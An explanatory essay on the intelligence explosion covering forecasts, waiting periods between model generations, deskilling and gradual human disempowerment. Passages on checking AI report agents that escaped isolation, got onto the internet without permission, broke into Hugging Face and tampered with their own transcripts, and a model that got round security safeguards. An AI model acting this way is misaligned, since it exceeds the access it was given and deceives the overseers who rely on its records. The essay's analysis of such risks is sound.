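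In Tadepalli's data, the staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Leaving compute aside, doubling the rate of progress would require total research effort to grow about 5.8-fold a year (2.4 squared). If hiring continued at the same pace, labour uplift would have to grow 2.4-fold every year to keep progress at twice its old rate, and faster than that for progress to keep accelerating.

AI might well improve that quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Some forecasters extend the recent trend, assuming that the gains will compound.

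People still do essential parts of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use and code, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

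Choosing a research direction may be among the last tasks AI takes over from people. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, and it can take months to learn whether a new direction works.

An intelligence explosion does not require full autonomy. In Tadepalli's model, people can keep doing part of the work, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough and AI also becomes more efficient. AI's share of Anthropic's research and development has grown very quickly, from under 1% to 26%. However, Claude may have taken over the easiest tasks first, in which case the next 26% could take longer. METR's factor of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it is consistent with both a feedback loop that is gaining speed and one large boost that will fade.

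## How fast could a takeoff be, and what do forecasters expect?

Forecasters have to guess whether the recent speed-up at Anthropic will last. In November 2026 some expected AI to surpass the best human experts within about a year, while others thought full automation would more likely arrive around 2040. Some of the disagreement is only about terms, because people use "fast" and "slow" takeoff in two different senses.

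### When "slow" means four years

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, which would count as moderate.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on the world economy. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its usual growth rate of about 3% a year, the economy takes more than twenty years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

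Christiano expected a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI, and should already raise economic growth a great deal. On this view, a slow takeoff would change the world sooner than a fast one would, because the changes would begin before anyone had built a superintelligence.

AI Impacts looked for precedents for a faster takeoff by checking whether world output had ever doubled at least four times as fast as in any earlier doubling. Its historical estimates contain two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one around the beginning of agriculture, but the Industrial Revolution does not meet the threshold.

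However, the two kinds of takeoff can look almost identical. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people at any job and its output triples every year. The table shows the numbers, with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
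| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% in the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff only just counts as fast. It would count as slow if AI output grew 2.9-fold a year instead of threefold. Either way, people watching the economic figures would have little warning. In year 2, AI contributes a tenth of world output and growth is 7%, but three years later the economy is 3.6 times as large.

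*Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that AI research could speed up in a similar way, with the last stages taking much less time than the first. So a takeoff can finish very quickly without any sudden discovery. A jump straight from weak AI to human-level AI would need something more, such as a single missing insight.

### Two old forecasts

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not come close. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess.

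Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. More than four-fifths of that period has passed without AI that exceeds people at everything, but several current forecasts fall in the years that remain.

Not every early forecast was too bold. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but one of the more cautious forecasters now gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. With so few cases, past forecasts are weak evidence about how far to trust today's.

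### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones:

- With an automated coder, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
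- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

The group's dates had been getting earlier throughout 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one. Nobody has observed the true threshold, so much of the forecast depended on judgement.

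*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that avoids this problem. It uses coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028 as the date for an automated coder.

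This calculation is easy to follow but sensitive to its inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current uplift, 1.04, would push it back to spring 2030. After weighing this method against two others, the three authors gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

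Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded within a week, on 10 November. Combining METR's estimate of the speed-up with its guess about how much of it was due to AI, they concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* had not expected this much acceleration until five months later. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

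| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
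| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the group's own model to match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their forecasts could be too late if the loop strengthens. The uplift method's forecast could also be too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model assumes the point that sceptics dispute.

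The last method uses the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress with many uncertain settings. It works as follows:

1. Choose random values for the uncertain settings and simulate the future, many times over.
2. Keep only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026.
3. See when a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the simulations that are left.

The median date is February 2027. It becomes later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because in most simulations where acceleration was 1.7 in November, it was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

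The authors judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them draw on the same few months of data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the company's recent progress turns out to be a temporary jump, most of the forecast dates will be too early.

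### What the August model missed

Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

A single miss should lower confidence in a model without refuting it. How much depends on how likely the result was under the alternatives. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model in August and gave the other 10% to a rival model in which this acceleration had a 40% chance, compared with 4% in the original. Multiplying the confidence in each model by the chance of the result gives 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the original and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the rival. Confidence in the original should therefore fall from 90% to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.04), or about 47%.

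Filtering leaves a faulty model's equations unchanged and selects the unusual settings under which they happen to give the right answer for November. Those settings may be wrong in other ways. In the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which agents could not design a fair test or recognise a dead end, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have been better than those tested.

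The measurement may be wrong instead. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that gain, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.24x, and the August model's error would be much smaller.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error without reaching strong conclusions. Progress was probably faster than they had expected, so moving their dates earlier was reasonable. But a model that misjudged the pace of progress three months ahead is a poor basis for a date as precise as February 2027. The simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on its equations, support the forecast better, though they are limited by the data they share.

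Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks it is too large. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some forecasters overreacted to METR's report because they had paid too little attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. He adds that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

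Christiano has also become more worried about the near future. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. If world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 test, because there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first.

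Patel's forecast changed almost as much. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. The new forecast depends on his view that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where results can be checked. If AI's judgement about experiments improves more slowly than its ability to prove theorems did, his dates are too early.

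### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects rapid progress but not an imminent explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an explosion in the next three years. Patel's introduction puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% for an explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

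Both identify a software-driven explosion as the main point of disagreement. By this, Erdil means a loop that continues through many tenfold improvements before it fades, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. He does not think the evidence is good enough to consider this likely.

Historical estimates of *r* give him some support, since the chess study he co-wrote and Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute both led to central estimates below 1. If *r* is below 1, rapid progress would depend on new data centres and new data, which take years to build and collect, so a date around 2040 is plausible.

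Kokotajlo assumes that most of AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, will disappear fairly quickly once AI automates AI research. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Someone could share both expectations and still put the chance of both happening in time below 50%. If a large acceleration, given full automation, is as likely as full automation itself, each needs a probability above about 71% for the combined chance to exceed 50%.

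Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, since they agree that a probability of either 20% or 50% is high enough to require serious preparation. Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Fast research and slow adoption

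The best-known argument for gradual change is about how AI spreads after the research is done. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal" because, although they transformed society, the change took decades and people and institutions controlled how they spread.

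Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Electric motors show how slow adoption can be. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and working practices around many small motors. Hospitals, banks and governments would likewise have to reorganise their work around AI, and where mistakes can kill people, they have good reasons to move slowly. Better models do not remove these delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

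Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, provides a useful way to place this argument. He divides the case for an imminent superintelligence into three claims:

1. AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

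Slow diffusion is mainly an objection to the third claim. It is a much weaker objection to the first, because AI companies are the first users of the technology they invent. They don't have to rebuild a factory or ask a regulator before using it, and AI's share of the work at Anthropic has grown over months rather than decades.

The disagreement over the third claim is about whether the people who adopt AI would still set the pace. If hospitals and factories have to reorganise themselves, decades is a sensible estimate for how long that would take. But a superintelligence, unlike electric motors, might plan the reorganisation, design the robots and run new companies that replace the old ones. Even then, customers would have to trust those companies, and governments would have to let them operate.

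Slow adoption also makes Christiano's test hard to apply. If AI became vastly more capable in one year but businesses took twenty years to adopt it, world output might never double in a single year. Economists could then find no fast takeoff in their figures, even though AI had already surpassed human researchers.

### Choosing the pace

All these dates could move if companies or governments chose to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

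Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

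Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

A large training run takes three months or more. If a run takes exactly 90 days and the company makes no progress while waiting to start the next one, a 14-day wait makes each round 16% longer and cuts the number of successive models from about 4.1 to 3.5 a year. A 60-day wait cuts the number to 2.4, and a 90-day wait cuts it to 2.

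The real effect is smaller because the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, separately used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. The last column shows Gould and Bostock's estimates, and the two before it show Lifland's.

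| Wait | Length relative to a 90-day training run | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 67–100% | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Later milestones are delayed by more than one waiting period because each new model has its own. Lifland estimates that postponing pre-training by six weeks has an even smaller effect, of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the postponement, so the later run can use better ones.

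These estimates come from the model that was wrong about November's acceleration, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But a rough upper limit on the delay, calculated without the model, is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Even if all progress stopped during every wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

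A waiting period makes each round of the loop longer without reducing what the round achieves. This makes it more like the late neutrons in Fermi's reactor than like Amodei's comparison, a control rod, which slows a reactor by absorbing neutrons. The shorter the loop, the more a given wait slows it. If better methods cut a training run to 30 days, a 14-day wait would make each round almost 50% longer, and a 60-day wait would triple its length. The wait also sets a minimum generation time, and in Ord's model a loop with such a minimum cannot produce a finite-time singularity.

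A minimum wait works only if it covers every important improvement. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a series of small upgrades might avoid it if each one seemed too minor to count. Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses part of this problem by starting the wait when the company files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The rule would cover a model once it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

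How long a delay needs to be depends on how long safety work takes. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but by Gould and Bostock's estimate, the waits he proposes would gain much less time than that. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

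## What would it mean for people to depend on machine progress?

AI companies can still bear the losses from slowing down, because their staff understand much of the work and could do parts of it without AI. That would change if AI took over AI research, and later other kinds of engineering. People would then depend on machines much more deeply than they do on cars or calculators.

Nearly everyone relies on technology they could not build. A patient with a pacemaker cannot design one, but some engineers can, and they also know how to test it, repair it and train their successors. Dependence in the stronger sense is a condition of a whole society, in which three things are true:

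1. No group of people can do the engineering.
2. No group of people can check it well enough to find serious mistakes.
3. People cannot stop it without great loss.

A technology can meet some of these conditions without the others. A country that shut down its power stations would suffer badly, but its engineers understand how the stations work. No grandmaster can match the best chess programs or explain all their moves, but people would lose very little by switching them off. If all three conditions hold, people may not notice that something is going wrong, and if they do, they may be unable to stop it without serious harm.

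People could depend on existing AI systems without needing better ones. They would depend on continued progress only if keeping the same systems would leave them worse off. For example, if attackers kept getting newer AI, a hospital might need newer AI just to keep its records safe.

### From Wiener's warning to Joy's drift

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always control a machine because they made it. Checkers programs were already learning from records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

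Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did. But a fast machine can finish a task long before anyone works out how, and by then criticism is useless. Speed alone can cause this problem, without superhuman intelligence, and Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines in some respects for a long time.

An off switch helps only if people know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but send back no information about their position, so the patients cannot stand. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

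He also thought that people wanted two incompatible things from machines, as slaveholders had from slaves: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Five years later, Good's proviso required both, since the ultraintelligent machine had to be docile enough to explain how to control it. Even if the machine were that docile, people would depend on it for the knowledge they needed to stay in charge.

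Neither of them explained why people would let things go so far. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes an argument that they might do so without deciding to. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read the passage in a book by Kurzweil before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but saw some merit in the reasoning.

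According to the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Meanwhile, society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. The machines are then in effective control, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people choosing to hand over power or the machines seizing it.

Joy raised such worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. His reply, which was about people merging with robots, doesn't answer Kaczynski's argument that people become dependent by getting used to each change.

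The argument leaves a gap, because people could let machines make decisions and still keep up their own ability to make them, as airline pilots do by practising flying without the autopilot. At least four mechanisms could prevent people from keeping up that ability.

### Skills that people stop using

The first mechanism is loss of skill. When AI takes over a task, experienced people get less practice. Beginners, who used to learn on the easier parts of the job, have fewer chances to start. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". As human work gets worse or scarcer, handing the next task to AI makes more sense.

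*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about experienced people. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. The study covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

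The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no better than before they had it.

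The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. A heavier workload could make endoscopists less careful. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this does not rule out an effect of workload. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

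Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the endoscopists may have lost the habit of looking hard rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma, and they might recover that habit quickly. The study did not follow them long enough to find out.

A randomised trial at Anthropic provides stronger evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not statistically significant.

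The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to supervise a machine that writes code. The trial was small and covered a single session, so it cannot show how much these engineers would have learned over a year. But they were randomly assigned, so we can be much more confident than in the Polish study that the AI caused the difference.

### Designs that people no longer understand

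Even experts who keep practising could fall behind if AI produces new designs faster than people can study them. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a major new training method, and one appears every six months, so they can keep up. If AI makes such methods appear ten times as often, a new one arrives every 18 days, and after a year the researchers understand two of the 20 new methods. The later methods may also build on earlier ones that nobody has studied, which makes them even harder to understand.

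Mathematicians have begun to worry about something similar. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The medallists agree that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but say that using these problems as a benchmark damages mathematics. Their central claim, quoted in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight.

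In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea on the way. According to a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, summarised by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), other mathematicians then discuss the idea, simplify it and write it up until students can learn it from a textbook, which can take decades or longer. If AI companies announce solutions faster than people can do this work, the answers pile up without the understanding that used to come with them. The medallists also fear for the training of new mathematicians, because teachers set problems mainly to develop students' abilities, not to get the answers.

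*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) nonetheless gives an example of this kind of learning. At about 11, Gowers, also a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He found that repeated differences of fourth and higher powers also end in a constant, a pattern that a finished proof of the theorem would not have taught him.

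The declaration is expert opinion, not a measurement of how much understanding mathematicians have lost, and its signatories have a stake in how much the world values their work. But mathematics is a useful early case because AI can already do much of the work. It also shows that people can lose their understanding of a field even when every answer is correct.

### Using AI to check AI

If AI systems produce more work than people can read, people have to use other AI systems to check it. That can work well if the checkers are good at finding mistakes and do not share the weaknesses of the systems they check.

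Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the serious mistakes in a program. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and overlooks the same mistakes, 10% still get through, and a hundred more copies would not help. People can discover that the reviewers share a blind spot only by finding the mistakes another way, which requires expertise they may be losing.

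Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose "both the opportunities and expertise" they need to find and fix problems. Chan and colleagues also call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved challenge and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. An AI system with the wrong goals could also sabotage the training of its successors, so a fault people missed in one generation would carry over into the next.

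One incident they describe shows how checking can fail. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. A human or AI reviewer who relies on such transcripts needs to know that they are accurate. The tampering did not keep the incident secret, but more capable agents might succeed.

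### The cost of opting out

A company that noticed all this could keep its human experts and have them review everything, but competition, the fourth mechanism, discourages this. Suppose two companies sell the same service, and careful human review doubles the time each takes to release an improvement. Neither gains an advantage while both do the review, but if one stops, it can release twice as many improvements and take customers from the other, which then has a strong reason to stop as well. Both might have preferred that everyone keep the reviewers.

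Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure, because a state that relies on people for defence and administration may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Amodei objects to a full pause for a similar reason, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Competition does not always have this effect. Airlines compete fiercely on price but still employ pilots, because regulators require every airline to have them and passengers would notice their absence. Human review is most at risk where customers cannot see whether it happens, where mistakes take years to appear, or where the competitors are countries with no common regulator.

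### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues combine these pressures into a broader argument about who has power in a society. Most accounts of losing control to AI involve a sudden takeover by a system with its own goals. In their account, AI improves gradually, and every system may do roughly what its owner asks. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
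2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their work.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence get weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can spend the money on changing the law.
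6. People could eventually lose all real influence over their future, and perhaps the means to survive.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil income need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

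Today, people and institutions such as companies and governments need each other. If AI did nearly all the work, people would still need these institutions, but the institutions would no longer need them. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would keep people fed, but also make them dependent on a state over which they had lost much of their leverage.

People might still be rich under this arrangement, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Joy quotes Moravec, who had earlier described something like the second possibility. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would drive prices so high that people could not afford to live. He added that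 governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

The comparison with oil states gives the argument only limited support. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people for work outside the oil industry.

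Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that every feedback loop in this account makes matters worse. In it, people hardly resist as they lose their influence, although conflict has accompanied technological change throughout history. Jedlička argues that voters, unions, professions and governments could change the outcome. They respond to what they expect, so they may act before AI is powerful enough to replace them. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

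Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that pressures in one area undermine resistance in another, as when companies use their new wealth to influence politics. Their answer explains how resistance could fail, but not why we should expect it to. The mathematicians' declaration, which gathered over 7,000 signatures within a week, is a small example of resistance, although signing a declaration is far easier than giving up a profitable technology.

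### How a fast takeoff would change the argument

If people lost influence gradually over decades, they would have many chances to respond through elections, new laws and changes in education. An intelligence explosion could remove most of those chances. Chan and colleagues, quoted in Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They want governments to prepare in advance because ordinary policymaking would be too slow.

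The three conditions for dependence would probably also arrive in a different order depending on the speed of the transition. In a gradual transition, experts might retire without successors while the technology was still fairly understandable. If the transition were fast, the experts would still be there with their skills intact, but they would no longer be able to follow the designs. If research went ten times as fast, a specialist who took a year off would miss ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

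The third condition might be met last. Hospitals, farms and factories could take years to reorganise around the new systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Meanwhile, people would still do most of the world's work, so governments would still need them, and switching off the most advanced AI might cause fairly little disruption. But people might not know in time that they ought to switch it off, which is the difficulty Wiener described.

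Speed would also change who gained power. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on many companies and states putting pressure on each other. In a fast takeoff, one of them might get so far ahead that it had no real competitors. Chan and colleagues note that checks on power work only while no one can vastly "out-think and out-execute the others". A government or company in that position could overpower institutions even while they still needed people. If its AI systems also ran the police and the army, it would need very few people to cooperate.

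### Don't people depend on experts already?

People already depend on other people's knowledge. A cup of coffee takes farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas, none of whom could do all the work alone. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the same point about proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces.

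People don't each have to understand the technology they use if they can trust specialists who understand it, just as they rely on specialists for coffee or group theory. Human specialists can question each other, train newcomers and go on strike, and they need the rest of society as much as it needs them. If no group of people understands an AI system's design, there are no specialists to trust, and the comparison with coffee or group theory no longer holds.

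AI might help preserve human expertise, because it can teach people as well as do the work for them. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or to explain the code it had written, did much better on the quiz than those who simply had it do the task. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with. Still, the result suggests that AI help need not prevent learning. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities give new explanations the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

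Teaching can preserve understanding where people have the time and a reason to learn, but it cannot make them learn as fast as AI might do research. A clear explanation can still be false, so students need some way to test it, such as by predicting what a system will do in a case the explanation did not cover. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. Good explanations help prevent that only if people still work through them.

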